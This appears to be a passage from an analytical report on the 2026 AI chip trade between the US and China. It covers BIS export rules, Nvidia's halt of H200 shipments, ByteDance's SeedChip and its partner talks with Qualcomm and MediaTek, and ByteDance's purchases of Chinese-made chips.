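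Until 15 January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence. The rule that took effect that day (Federal Register, 2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits. Nvidia's newer B200 does not, because its memory delivers 8,000 gigabytes a second.

To get this treatment, the exporter has to meet several conditions:

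- The chip was already on sale in the US when the rule came out.
- The exports will not delay American customers' orders or take foundry capacity away from chips meant for them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau stay within half of what American customers receive.
- The buyer checks its own customers and keeps barred users from reaching the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment, in the US, before it leaves.
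- The exporter lists the remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are.

The last condition is awkward for ByteDance because Volcano Engine rents computing power to other companies. Nvidia would have had to give the US government a list of the Chinese customers who would use ByteDance's H200s.

The lenient policy covers only chips exported from the US. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS still refuses by default to license chips sent to China from outside the US. Nvidia therefore had to bring the chips into the US first, where the laboratory tested them and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxes the chips as imports.

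BIS also kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' operations outside China. ByteDance could hope to get H200s for a data centre near Beijing but not for one it owned in Malaysia. This restriction may have been weak in practice. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an 18-month gap in enforcement that may have let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence. BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that such sales need one. Bloomberg, cited by Tech Times, reported that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether the gap had ever existed.

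### Ten approved buyers and few deliveries

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, around the time of Trump's summit with Xi in May 2026. In mid-July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, said that H200s had begun to reach China but only in very limited numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

By the autumn the main obstacle to Nvidia's sales was the Chinese government. Chinese companies needed its separate approval to import the chips, and it did not want them to rely more on American technology. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing would not approve imports on a large scale (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

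Beijing allowed some H200s into China. Several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of them in the preceding months, according to Reuters' sources. ByteDance was probably one of these companies, since it had American approval and was one of China's largest buyers of AI chips. It has not published how many H200s it ordered or received.

An allotment of that size would have been far below ByteDance's plans. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports the only public price for an H200 in China that autumn, 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each for two cards that a university bought on 21 October. Even at that price, 10,000 H200s would cost 4.4 billion yuan, about 5 per cent of the 85 billion that ByteDance had reportedly set aside for AI processors in 2026. Unless ByteDance received many more, it could spend most of the money it had meant for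 Nvidia on other suppliers.

A university buying two cards pays much more per card than a company buying thousands, so the price is a poor guide to what ByteDance paid, but it does show how scarce the chips were. By late October, a mainland quote for a server with eight H200s was about three times as high as a year earlier, though EconoTimes did not establish that anyone bought at that price.

### Nvidia stops shipping

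On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products, which include the H200, to China in the quarter ended 25 October. She added, "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter excluded these sales, as *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) also reported. Kress did not say why Nvidia had stopped or whether it might start again.

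The quarter's $2.4 billion in licensed sales is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. ByteDance reportedly paid about $10,000 for each H20 in 2024, and Nvidia is unlikely to have charged less for the much more powerful H200. At $10,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $6 billion, two and a half times the licensed sales. Sales in earlier quarters cannot account for much of the difference if deliveries were still very limited in July. Nvidia may not yet have booked many of the chips as sales, some may have arrived by other routes, or the two sources may have overestimated the number. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so legally sending the chips there requires a licence. If all 600,000 were licensed, the 50 per cent cap would imply that American customers had received at least 1.2 million H200s.

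American politics had changed shortly before the halt. Huang had resigned the week before, partly over an affair with the head of a company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips into China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). This brought closer scrutiny of all Nvidia's business with China, as CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) noted. Beijing's restrictions are an obvious reason for the halt, since Nvidia had little to gain by adding to a stockpile that could not cross the border, but they were not new, and Nvidia had just sold $2.4 billion of chips despite them.

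Nvidia's new leaders reacted quickly. On the day Kress spoke, the company announced a board committee on national security, export controls and trade risk. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Caixin found the new management clearly more cautious about China than Huang had been. The evidence for a political motive is circumstantial, but such a motive fits the timing better than Beijing's restrictions do. Both may well have contributed, because Nvidia gave up fewer sales by being cautious when imports were blocked.

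### What the rules of 16 November bar

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed new export rules the day before Kress's statement. The rules are mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in other countries' data centres, according to its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for artificial intelligence. The rules alone do not explain the halt, because their official summary does not withdraw the January policy on the H200. The press release also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although BIS normally writes export controls.

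BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia that it could not buy there.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre if they know it will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with a significant volume of computing power. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work among them. BIS will decide on applications case by case. Operators that already provide more than this threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get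 a licence.

According to BIS, the data-centre control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers and social media companies, because they do not pose the same security threat. ByteDance could therefore go on renting Nvidia chips abroad to choose videos for TikTok users, but it could not count on the exemption for its chatbots or its video generator, Seedance. The distinction may be hard to enforce, since the same server can both rank videos and run a language model.

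The rules also require a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies' own operations there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

The rules cover chips made abroad for Chinese companies. Under their stricter foundry checks, Samsung now needs a licence to make a modern SeedChip. BIS says these checks give the government oversight of companies that "seek to leverage advanced semiconductor production capabilities in third countries", as ByteDance would if Samsung made SeedChip.

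China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the US acted unilaterally on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China could easily respond by tightening limits on H200 imports, but Nvidia had already stopped shipping those chips.

### Would SeedChip have hurt Nvidia?

The February news led to claims that SeedChip would hurt Nvidia. To test them, we have to guess how much of an H200's work one SeedChip could do.

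The first two guesses in the table below describe the same chip, roughly the best that Samsung could have made for ByteDance in February without a US licence. It would have a tenth of an H200's computing power and a memory speed of 2.5 terabytes a second, 52 per cent of an H200's. The third guess is that SeedChip equals the H200, and Samsung would have needed a licence to make such a chip for ByteDance.

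For the price of an H200, the table uses the university's $65,000 as an upper limit and the H20's $10,000 as a lower one.

| One SeedChip equals | SeedChips made | H200 equivalents | Value at $10,000 per H200 | Value at $65,000 per H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 H200 (computing power) | 100,000 | 10,000 | $0.1 billion | $0.65 billion |
| 0.1 H200 (computing power) | 350,000 | 35,000 | $0.35 billion | $2.3 billion |
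| 0.52 H200 (memory speed) | 100,000 | 52,000 | $0.52 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 0.52 H200 (memory speed) | 350,000 | 182,000 | $1.8 billion | $11.8 billion |
| 1 H200 | 100,000 | 100,000 | $1 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 1 H200 | 350,000 | 350,000 | $3.5 billion | $22.8 billion |

The middle rows are the most useful, because ByteDance would probably use such a chip mainly to produce answers, where memory speed matters most. In those rows, the 100,000 chips planned for 2026 would replace H200s worth 0.2 to 1.4 times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the October quarter.

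The true price is between the two limits. If all ten approved companies had each received 10,000 H200s in that quarter, the $2.4 billion in licensed sales would come to $24,000 per chip. This is only a rough check because Reuters' sources spoke of "several" companies and gave no exact dates. At $24,000, the 100,000 SeedChips would replace $1.2 billion of H200s, half of one quarter's licensed sales. The 350,000 SeedChips would replace $4.4 billion, perhaps over several years.

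All these figures overstate Nvidia's loss because they assume that ByteDance would otherwise have bought the H200s. It could not have done so in 2026, because Beijing was letting in far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. SeedChips would have added to ByteDance's supply without reducing Nvidia's sales. ByteDance would also want H200s largely for training, which SeedChip, an inference chip, presumably could not do well. After 17 November, Nvidia no longer forecast any licensed Hopper sales to China that SeedChip could displace.

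SeedChip would have mattered much more to ByteDance than to Nvidia. For inference, 100,000 SeedChips would do the work of 52,000 H200s, five times as much as an allotment of 10,000 H200s. They could also take over chatbot work from ByteDance's existing Nvidia chips, freeing those for training.

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments each cost Nvidia far more business in China than SeedChip could have. If both governments later allowed free sales, ByteDance could choose between H200s and its own chips for each new data centre, and each SeedChip that worked well could replace an Nvidia sale. The American tariff would strengthen the case for SeedChip if Nvidia passed it on to buyers. ByteDance might benefit even without building many of its own chips, because a credible alternative would help it bargain for lower prices.

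### Do US sales keep China dependent or make it stronger?

Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Supporters of selling usually argue that Chinese engineers who write their software for Nvidia's chips will find it hard to switch, and that revenue from the sales will fund American research instead of Huawei's. Washington would also keep the power to cut off a supply China needed.

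Beijing seems to take this argument seriously. It has held back hundreds of thousands of chips that its own companies wanted, which it would hardly have done if it were not worried about dependence. ByteDance has also built its improvements to inference software around Nvidia's hardware and tools, which gives the argument some support.

Critics answer that the chips directly strengthen Chinese AI companies, because their main shortage is computing power. An allotment of 10,000 H200s is substantial. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, which have the H100's computing power but slower links between chips. Leading models in 2026 take much more computing power to train, but a company could still run many large experiments on 10,000 H200s.

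The dependence argument is also weakened because Beijing decides how many chips arrive. Beijing can admit enough for the most urgent training and keep the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers. China then gets much of the benefit while its companies continue moving to domestic hardware.

ByteDance's history suggests that access to Nvidia's chips doesn't stop a company from designing its own. ByteDance kept hiring chip engineers while it was ordering more than 200,000 H20s in 2024, and it was reportedly developing SeedChip while it hoped to buy H200s. Supporters of sales could fairly reply that ByteDance never had a secure supply. Washington required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, opened the way for the H200 in December and tightened its rules again in November 2026, and Nvidia has now stopped shipping by its own choice. Customers come to depend on a supplier when they trust it to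 deliver, and policy changes every few months give them good reason to look for another.

The evidence from 2026 supports the critics of H200 sales more than the supporters. China can use the computing power immediately, while dependence takes years to build, and Beijing was actively preventing it. The case for selling is stronger for chips like the H20, which are good at inference but slow at training. Chinese-made chips can already do some of that inference, so selling H20s would add less to China's capabilities and would take orders away from its chipmakers. H20s can still help with training, because companies use large amounts of inference to train models by trial and error. But Washington allowed the H200, whose main advantage over the H20 is in training.

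## Qualcomm, MediaTek and ByteDance's own processor, May to October 2026

While Nvidia's deliveries to China stayed small, ByteDance was looking for chips from companies that design them for other businesses. Between May and October 2026, news reports linked it to Qualcomm, the American company best known for smartphone chips, and to MediaTek, Qualcomm's Taiwanese competitor. The reports differ on how far ByteDance had got with Qualcomm. One also mentions a finished ByteDance chip design, which could be SeedChip.

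### What a custom-chip partner supplies

A company that wants its own chip can decide what the chip should compute and leave as much of the remaining work as it likes to a partner. Broadcom and Marvell dominate this business, according to The Next Web's *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance* (2026). Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance had discussed a 5nm AI chip with Broadcom that year.

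Much of what it supplies is ready-made circuit blocks. The customer may design the arithmetic units itself, but the chip also needs circuits that read its memory and exchange data with other chips. The fastest links carry more than 100 billion bits a second over one pair of wires, and engineers have to adapt the circuits to each manufacturing process. A block that already works in other chips saves time and makes faulty samples less likely.

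Qualcomm acquired blocks of this kind in 2025 by buying the connectivity company AlphaWave Semi for about $2.4 billion. Converge Digest wrote that the purchase put Qualcomm alongside competitors that were expanding into fast links and custom AI chips. According to Sunil (2026), in *TikTok owner ByteDance in advanced talks to buy custom AI chips*, MediaTek can offer its customers NVLink Fusion, a set of Nvidia connectors that lets a custom chip plug into Nvidia's larger systems. No outlet has reported that a ByteDance chip would use it.

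The partner can also do the physical design for a particular foundry's process. It then orders substrates, arranges packaging and testing, and delivers finished parts.

In 2026 a partner's priority access to foundry capacity may have been worth more to ByteDance than its engineering. Foundries favor large customers that order every year, and Qualcomm and MediaTek buy large numbers of wafers for phone chips, often on the same processes that AI chips use. A newcomer ordering 100,000 chips has much less influence. Unlike ByteDance, both companies are also approved designers under the US foundry rule.

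In return, the partner charges for its work and usually adds a margin to every chip. In the invented example earlier, ByteDance spent $400 million developing a chip that cost $6,000 and replaced a $10,000 one. Suppose a partner halves the development cost but adds $1,000 to the price of each chip. ByteDance would break even at about 67,000 chips instead of 100,000, but above 200,000 chips it would save more by doing the work itself. On these figures, a partner would suit SeedChip's planned first-year output but not the full 350,000 chips.

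### An agreement in May, talks in June

On 26 May, Bloomberg reported that Qualcomm had agreed to supply ByteDance with millions of ASICs for its AI agent software, which carries out multi-step tasks for users. According to Quartz, a separate source told Bloomberg that Qualcomm would also help ByteDance produce a chip it had already finished designing. Qualcomm declined to comment, and ByteDance did not reply. Bloomberg said the deal appeared to comply with US export controls and named TSMC as one foundry that could make such chips.

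Reuters' *Qualcomm in talks to provide custom chip-design services to ByteDance, sources say*, published four weeks later on 24 June, described a much less certain arrangement. Four people told Reuters the companies were still in talks. Three sources said the outcome was uncertain and ByteDance could choose other partners. Two said the chips would use some of AlphaWave's technology. One said the talks were about video processing units, which ByteDance hoped to have in mass production by the end of the year. These chips convert uploaded clips into other formats and don't run language models.

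Both reports could be right if ByteDance had agreed to buy one chip and was still negotiating over the design of another. Sunil takes this view, listing a supply deal already reached and separate talks about design services. The Next Web also treats the two as separate, but says the companies were still discussing the supply of ASICs. In October, Bloomberg again said that ByteDance had reached a deal with Qualcomm for millions of AI chips, according to DoNews's *消息称字节跳动洽谈采购联发科 AI 芯片用于数据中心* (2026).

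This explanation is hard to reconcile with Reuters' June report that ByteDance would become an early customer of Qualcomm's design business only if the talks succeeded. Engineers usually design an ASIC for a particular customer, so if Qualcomm had designed millions of them for ByteDance, ByteDance was already a customer of that business in May. Perhaps Qualcomm was selling ByteDance an inference chip from its own range and Bloomberg's sources loosely called it an ASIC. The May agreement may also have covered only outline terms.

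Qualcomm's statements are too vague to decide between these possibilities. On 29 April, Qualcomm (2026) said that a custom chip for a "leading hyperscaler", a company with very large data centres, was on track to start shipping later in the year. If that customer was ByteDance, the two companies were well past negotiating over that chip by June. The customer could equally have been Amazon, with which Qualcomm announced a collaboration in September. At its investor day, held on the day of the Reuters report, Qualcomm (2026) set a target of more than $15 billion in data-centre revenue by its 2029 fiscal year. Its press release did not mention ByteDance.

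So there is good evidence that the companies were working on something together, but the supply agreement rests on Bloomberg's unnamed sources alone.

### How many chips could Qualcomm deliver?

Qualcomm's later forecasts make it hard to believe that ByteDance would receive millions of large AI chips soon. *Qualcomm's (NASDAQ: QCOM) Chip Margins Crater* (Prior, 2026) reports that the company expected more than $650 million of data-centre revenue in the December quarter of 2026 and $5 billion in the fiscal year ending in September 2027. If the entire $5 billion came from selling ByteDance two million chips, each would cost $2,500, a quarter of what ByteDance reportedly paid for an Nvidia H20. Qualcomm has other data-centre customers, so the average price would have to be even lower.

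Memory supply is another problem. If each of the two million chips used two stacks of high-bandwidth memory, they would need four million stacks, and by October Samsung had sold all it expected to make in 2027. The ASICs could be small and use cheaper memory, or Qualcomm could deliver them over several years. Bloomberg's figure might also be the number ByteDance hoped to buy rather than a firm order.

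Wheatley's *The chips are down* (2026) describes the $650 million as revenue that Qualcomm had already earned in the September quarter. That is probably a mistake. Phones, cars and connected devices brought in $9.0 billion of the quarter's $10.4 billion in revenue (EconoTimes, *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter*, 2026). Patent licensing normally brings in about as much as the remaining $1.4 billion, which would leave little room for another $650 million.

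ByteDance also faces more competition for Qualcomm's chips than it did in May. Under the September agreement, Amazon can buy up to $60 billion of Qualcomm's AI data-centre chips and earns the right to buy Qualcomm shares as its purchases grow. On 4 November, Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, told analysts, "We don't have a demand issue; it's a supply issue". Qualcomm's phone-chip revenue had fallen by 26 per cent from a year earlier, which may have freed some wafers for other products, but evidently not enough. Amon also said that another large data-centre operator, which he did not name, had ordered chips for optical connections.

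If ByteDance receives two million ASICs, that will be twenty times the number of SeedChips it planned to make in 2026. The ASICs would do much the same work as SeedChip, because agent software depends on inference. So SeedChip would be a fairly small part of ByteDance's supply unless each chip was far more powerful than Qualcomm's.

### The next server processor

On 29 June, five days after the Reuters report, Chen said Qualcomm was working with ByteDance on a different project, ByteDance's next central processor (CPU), to speed up development and help secure factory capacity. Chen describes the cooperation as already in progress and does not mention a signed contract.

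Three people told Chen that ByteDance planned to finish the design by early 2027 and mass-produce the chip in the second half of that year. One of them also described the early version already in use. Another source said demand was so urgent that ByteDance might send the new design to a factory sooner.

An AI chip such as SeedChip does the arithmetic inside the model, while a CPU runs the software around it, so the two do not compete. CPUs do much of the work when an agent searches the web, runs a program it has just written and decides what to do with the result. ByteDance therefore needs more CPUs as its customers move from chatbots to agents.

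The Next Web reports that ByteDance designs CPUs on Arm and RISC-V, two sets of basic instructions that software uses to control a processor. Arm charges for its designs, while RISC-V is an open standard that anyone may use, which makes it attractive to a Chinese company worried about foreign suppliers. Chen does not say which one the new processor uses.

Since 19 November, foundries have had to presume that any chip a Chinese company designs for an advanced process is a restricted AI chip. This applies even to CPUs, which do comparatively little AI arithmetic and so are hardly affected by US performance limits. Qualcomm could overcome the presumption only if it counted as the processor's designer, and helping ByteDance finish the chip might not be enough. ByteDance may therefore need a US licence for a processor that it could probably have had made without one in June.

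### MediaTek in October

On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was in advanced talks to buy custom data-centre chips from MediaTek. *ByteDance nears chip supply deal with MediaTek for data centres* (Manoj, 2026) says Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The companies had not settled on the number of chips, and the deal was not final. TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026) says ByteDance could become MediaTek's second-largest ASIC customer, after Google.

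MediaTek's work for Google is a point in its favour, because ByteDance would be dealing with a company that had already helped to produce a large AI chip. MediaTek has reportedly won major orders for Google's TPU, an AI chip Google uses in its own data centres, and seemed to be challenging Broadcom for that business, according to Liu (2026) in *MediaTek widens ASIC services as market share surges*.

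MediaTek needs customers of this size. It expected about $2 billion from AI chips in 2026, and Bloomberg reported that it wanted 15 per cent of an $80 billion market in 2027, which would be $12 billion, six times the 2026 figure. Liu gives the target as 15 to 20 per cent, and the top of that range would be $16 billion.

ByteDance may have approached MediaTek because Qualcomm could not supply enough chips. Amon's remark about supply supports this explanation, though he made it three weeks later and did not mention ByteDance. ByteDance may also have wanted a second supplier to bargain with, or its talks with Qualcomm may have gone badly. It was planning to buy more than it had planned to in February. It was considering capital expenditure of up to $70 billion in 2026 and as much as $100 billion in 2027 if conditions were good, and it had borrowed $30 billion in September. At the exchange rate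 Quartz used in May, $70 billion is about 476 billion yuan, or about three times the 160 billion in the SeedChip report, although that figure covered only AI-related procurement.

In September, Nvidia said it was investing $3.5 billion in MediaTek by buying most of a $3.9 billion issue of bonds that can be converted into shares. If MediaTek's deal with ByteDance goes ahead, Nvidia could gain indirectly from sales to a Chinese customer that it has stopped supplying with the H200.

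Sunil notes that a custom chip has to meet the same US performance limits as any other. MediaTek has no advanced factory of its own, so it needs a foundry willing to make chips for a Chinese buyer, and TSMC became more cautious about such orders in November. As an approved designer, MediaTek is better placed than ByteDance to satisfy the foundry. Neither company seems to have announced a signed agreement by early December.

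The table sets these projects beside SeedChip.

| Chip | Partner | Latest reported stage | Volume | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASICs for AI agents | Qualcomm | Supply agreed (May) | Millions | Unnamed sources, Bloomberg |
| Finished ByteDance design, type unknown | Qualcomm | Due to go through production (May) | Not reported | One person, Bloomberg |
| Custom chips, type mostly unclear | Qualcomm | Talks (June) | Not reported | Three people, Reuters |
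| Video processing units | Qualcomm | Talks, with mass production hoped for by the end of 2026 (June) | Not reported | One person, Reuters |
| Next server CPU | Qualcomm, in a supporting role | In design, with mass production planned for the second half of 2027 (June) | Not reported | Three people, Chen |
| Custom data-centre ASICs | MediaTek | Advanced talks (October) | Undecided | Unnamed sources, Bloomberg |
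| SeedChip | Samsung | Talks, with samples due by the end of March (February) | At least 100,000 in 2026 | Two people for the talks and samples, Mo and colleagues |

The rows may overlap. The video processing units are probably among the custom chips that Reuters' other sources described, and either could be the finished design in Bloomberg's report.

### Is the finished design SeedChip?

The timing fits. If ByteDance really expected SeedChip samples by the end of March, its engineers had finished the design by early February at the latest, so a source could accurately have called it finished in May. By then ByteDance would have needed production capacity, and Samsung had said its advanced lines were full. Qualcomm could have helped secure it, as it reportedly did for the CPU.

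SeedChip was also the only one of ByteDance's own AI chips that reporters had described as close to production. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ByteDance says little about its chips and was working on several kinds.

ByteDance was still working on Chen's new CPU a month later, so it cannot be the finished design. ByteDance had finished the early CPU and might have wanted many more units, but it had evidently managed to make that chip without the help Bloomberg describes.

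The video processor is a more serious alternative. If it matched the fastest times in the earlier SeedChip schedule, eight weeks from tape-out to samples and six weeks for testing, the design would have had to reach a factory by about 24 September for mass production to start by the end of the year. That was only three months after the Reuters report, and even OpenAI's unusually fast Jalapeño project took nine months from initial design to tape-out. So if the year-end target was realistic, most of the design work on the video processor must have been done before June. ByteDance has had a group for video chips since 2022. But Reuters' source said the companies were discussing the design of these chips, which suggests that they were not quite finished.

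The June Reuters report gives a small reason to doubt that the finished design was SeedChip. It mentioned the inference chip as something Reuters had reported earlier and did not connect it with Qualcomm. Two of its reporters, Potkin and Mo, had also worked on the February story, so they were more likely than most to hear of such a connection, although their sources in June may have known only about the design talks.

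Samsung's role creates another difficulty. If the March samples were on schedule, a factory would already have had SeedChip's layout. If that factory was Samsung's, Qualcomm could have managed the order, but ByteDance would have needed little of Qualcomm's engineering. Moving the chip to TSMC through Qualcomm would have required engineers to redo much of the layout, making production in 2026 very unlikely.

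The chip in the May report could plausibly be either SeedChip or the video processor. According to Quartz's account of the Bloomberg report, the source did not say what the chip does or which foundry would make it. If it was SeedChip, ByteDance was looking for help with production within about three months of the reported Samsung talks, perhaps because those talks had not secured enough capacity. But if it was the video processor, the report is not evidence of SeedChip's progress.

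## Chinese-made chips in ByteDance's supply, June to December 2026

Chips designed by Qualcomm or MediaTek would still come from a foundry outside China, so a change in US rules could cut off the supply. ByteDance was also buying AI chips that Chinese companies design and have made in China, but Chinese factories cannot make as many advanced chips as their customers want.

### A larger budget and a larger Chinese share

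ByteDance had raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 from a preliminary 160 billion yuan to more than 200 billion, according to two people cited in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). One of them attributed the increase partly to rising memory prices, so some of the extra money would not buy more computing power. A Bloomberg report later in May, relayed by Quartz, also put the AI infrastructure budget at 200 billion yuan, or about $29.4 billion.

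Feng also reports that Chinese AI chips received a proportionally larger share of the new budget, but gives no figure. The reported purchases offer a rough idea of its size:

| Supplier | Reported purchase | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Ascend chips, planned for 2026 | More than 40 billion yuan |
| Cambricon | About 200,000 Siyuan 590 chips, ordered in advance | 9 to 11 billion yuan |
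| Iluvatar CoreX | At least 50,000 chips in 2026, mostly for inference | 0.6 billion yuan |
| Baidu's Kunlunxin | Under consideration in June | Not reported |

The values for Cambricon and Iluvatar are estimates based on average prices. The first three rows total about 50 billion yuan, a quarter of the enlarged budget. Cambricon may have delivered some of its chips before 2026, and the Huawei figure was a plan.

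### Huawei and Cambricon

In December 2025, TechNode (2025) relayed a Chinese report that ByteDance, which had bought almost no Huawei Ascend chips that year, planned to buy more than 40 billion yuan's worth in 2026. Huawei had struggled to sell its earlier Ascend 910C to large private companies. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, they were happier with the new 950PR because it responded faster and was more compatible with Nvidia's CUDA software. After successful tests, ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order it.

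A 950PR cost between 50,000 and 70,000 yuan, according to RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026). At those prices, the 40 billion yuan ByteDance planned to spend would buy 570,000 to 800,000 chips. Huawei aimed to ship only about 750,000 to all its customers in 2026, according to a Reuters summary in Ben's Bites' *Sources*. ByteDance's spending would also make up nearly half of the $12 billion in AI chip revenue that Huawei expected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, and Alibaba and Tencent had placed orders too. Either ByteDance's figure included servers and networking equipment, or much of the order would arrive after 2026.

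ByteDance ordered more than 100,000 of Huawei's older Ascend 910B chips in 2024 but had received only about 30 per cent of them when Wccftech's *ByteDance Reportedly Acquires 100,000 of Huawei’s Ascend 910B AI Chips* appeared.

Cambricon depends on ByteDance more than Huawei does. Tom's Hardware reports that one customer provided about 80 per cent of Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025, and that Chinese media identify this customer as ByteDance. The article cites Caixin for the advance order of 200,000 Siyuan 590s. TrendForce estimates that the 590 is only 15 to 20 per cent faster than the Siyuan 290. The 590's successor, the 690, was due by the end of 2025, but TrendForce relayed rumours that Cambricon would make only limited numbers, and not before the second half of 2026.

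Cambricon wanted to ship 500,000 AI chips in 2026 but seems to have been well short of that pace by the summer. Its 2025 revenue was 6.5 billion yuan, and estimates of its output that year range from 116,000 to 142,000 chips, which implies an average price of 46,000 to 56,000 yuan. In the first half of 2026, its cloud products brought in 5.99 billion yuan, according to TrendForce. If prices had not changed, that revenue would correspond to 107,000 to 131,000 chips.

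### The Iluvatar order

In June, ByteDance was negotiating with a much smaller supplier, Iluvatar CoreX of Shanghai, which had until then mainly supplied government projects. Two people told Reuters that Iluvatar would ship ByteDance at least 50,000 chips in 2026, mostly for inference, although the terms were not final (ARY News, *ByteDance to purchase AI chips from Iluvatar CoreX*, 2026). The order would exceed Iluvatar's total shipments in 2025, which *5万GPU芯片大采购背后* (巨潮WAVE, 2026) puts at 45,000 chips, citing the research firm IDC, while Huawei shipped 812,000 that year.

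Lv and Chen (2026) report in *ByteDance Is in Talks to Buy Iluvatar AI Chips, Sources Say* that the talks covered Iluvatar's Zhikai chips for inference and its Tiangai chips for training. They also report that ByteDance had separated its supply chains for the two kinds of work. This lets it buy cheap chips to run Doubao even if they can't train a model. The brokerage Huatai Securities estimates the average price of a Zhikai chip at 12,000 yuan, a sixth to a quarter of the price of a 950PR. If all 50,000 chips were Zhikais, ByteDance would pay 600 million yuan, or 0.3 per cent of its budget.

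Nobody has reported how fast ByteDance's models run on a Zhikai, so it is hard to judge from the low price whether the chip is good value. Iluvatar's newest training chip, the Tiangai 300, beat Nvidia's H200 in some tests of inference and video or image generation, according to DIGITIMES's *Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai 300 tops Nvidia H200 in select AI inference tests* (2026). But Iluvatar chose the tests, and published the results more than four months after news of the ByteDance talks.

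Reports also differ on whether ByteDance had completed the deal. Three days after the Reuters story, Liu (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post that ByteDance had already "quietly bought tens of thousands" of Iluvatar processors at a favourable price. ByteDance may have bought a first batch and then negotiated over a larger one, or the two sets of sources may have described the same purchase at different stages. Liu also wrote that ByteDance was talking to other small Chinese chipmakers.

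### What limits Chinese supply

Most of these suppliers need the same scarce factory capacity. Cambricon planned to rely on a 7nm process called N+2 at SMIC, China's leading foundry, according to Tom's Hardware. SMIC cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC and Samsung use for their finest circuits, so it has to print the same layer several times with older machines, which takes longer and creates more chances for defects.

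Suppose a Chinese factory had three times the defect rate in the earlier wafer example. It would need about 680 wafers instead of 440 to make 100,000 working chips of 214 square millimetres, and about 18,000 instead of 3,600 to make as many chips the size of Nvidia's H100. The tripled rate is only an assumption, but the calculation shows how a higher defect rate can use up a factory's output.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the second constraint. US rules stop Samsung and SK Hynix from selling current HBM to Chinese chipmakers without a licence. Huawei has developed its own memory, and the 950PR carries 128 gigabytes of it, according to the research group Epoch AI. Smaller chip designers have to find a Chinese supplier or use existing stocks.

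Model designers can reduce the need for memory. When the Chinese AI company MiniMax adapted its M4 model to Huawei's 950DT and Alibaba's newest chips, it cut the context stored for each token to a quarter of its previous size and moved most of it to ordinary solid-state drives, Yicai reported in December. In the earlier example, where 32 users share a 20-gigabyte model and store 4.1 gigabytes of context each, an H200 could give each user at most 32 tokens a second. With a quarter of the context, a chip with a third of the H200's memory speed could give each user 30. The H200 would also benefit, reaching 91, so better model design relieves the shortage without removing Nvidia's advantage.

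Packaging substrates are scarce too. In September, ByteDance was competing for them with Huawei's HiSilicon, the processor designer Hygon and large packaging companies, according to Wang.

ByteDance was reportedly preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on substrates by 2030. That is half of its 2026 budget, for a part that normally makes up a small share of a chip's cost. If a large substrate cost 2,000 yuan (an invented price), 100 billion yuan would buy 50 million a year, about 60 times the number of AI chips Huawei shipped in 2025. The figure may cover complete packages or other components, or it may be wrong. The shortage is more plausible, since Wang's supply-chain sources describe several companies competing for the same capacity.

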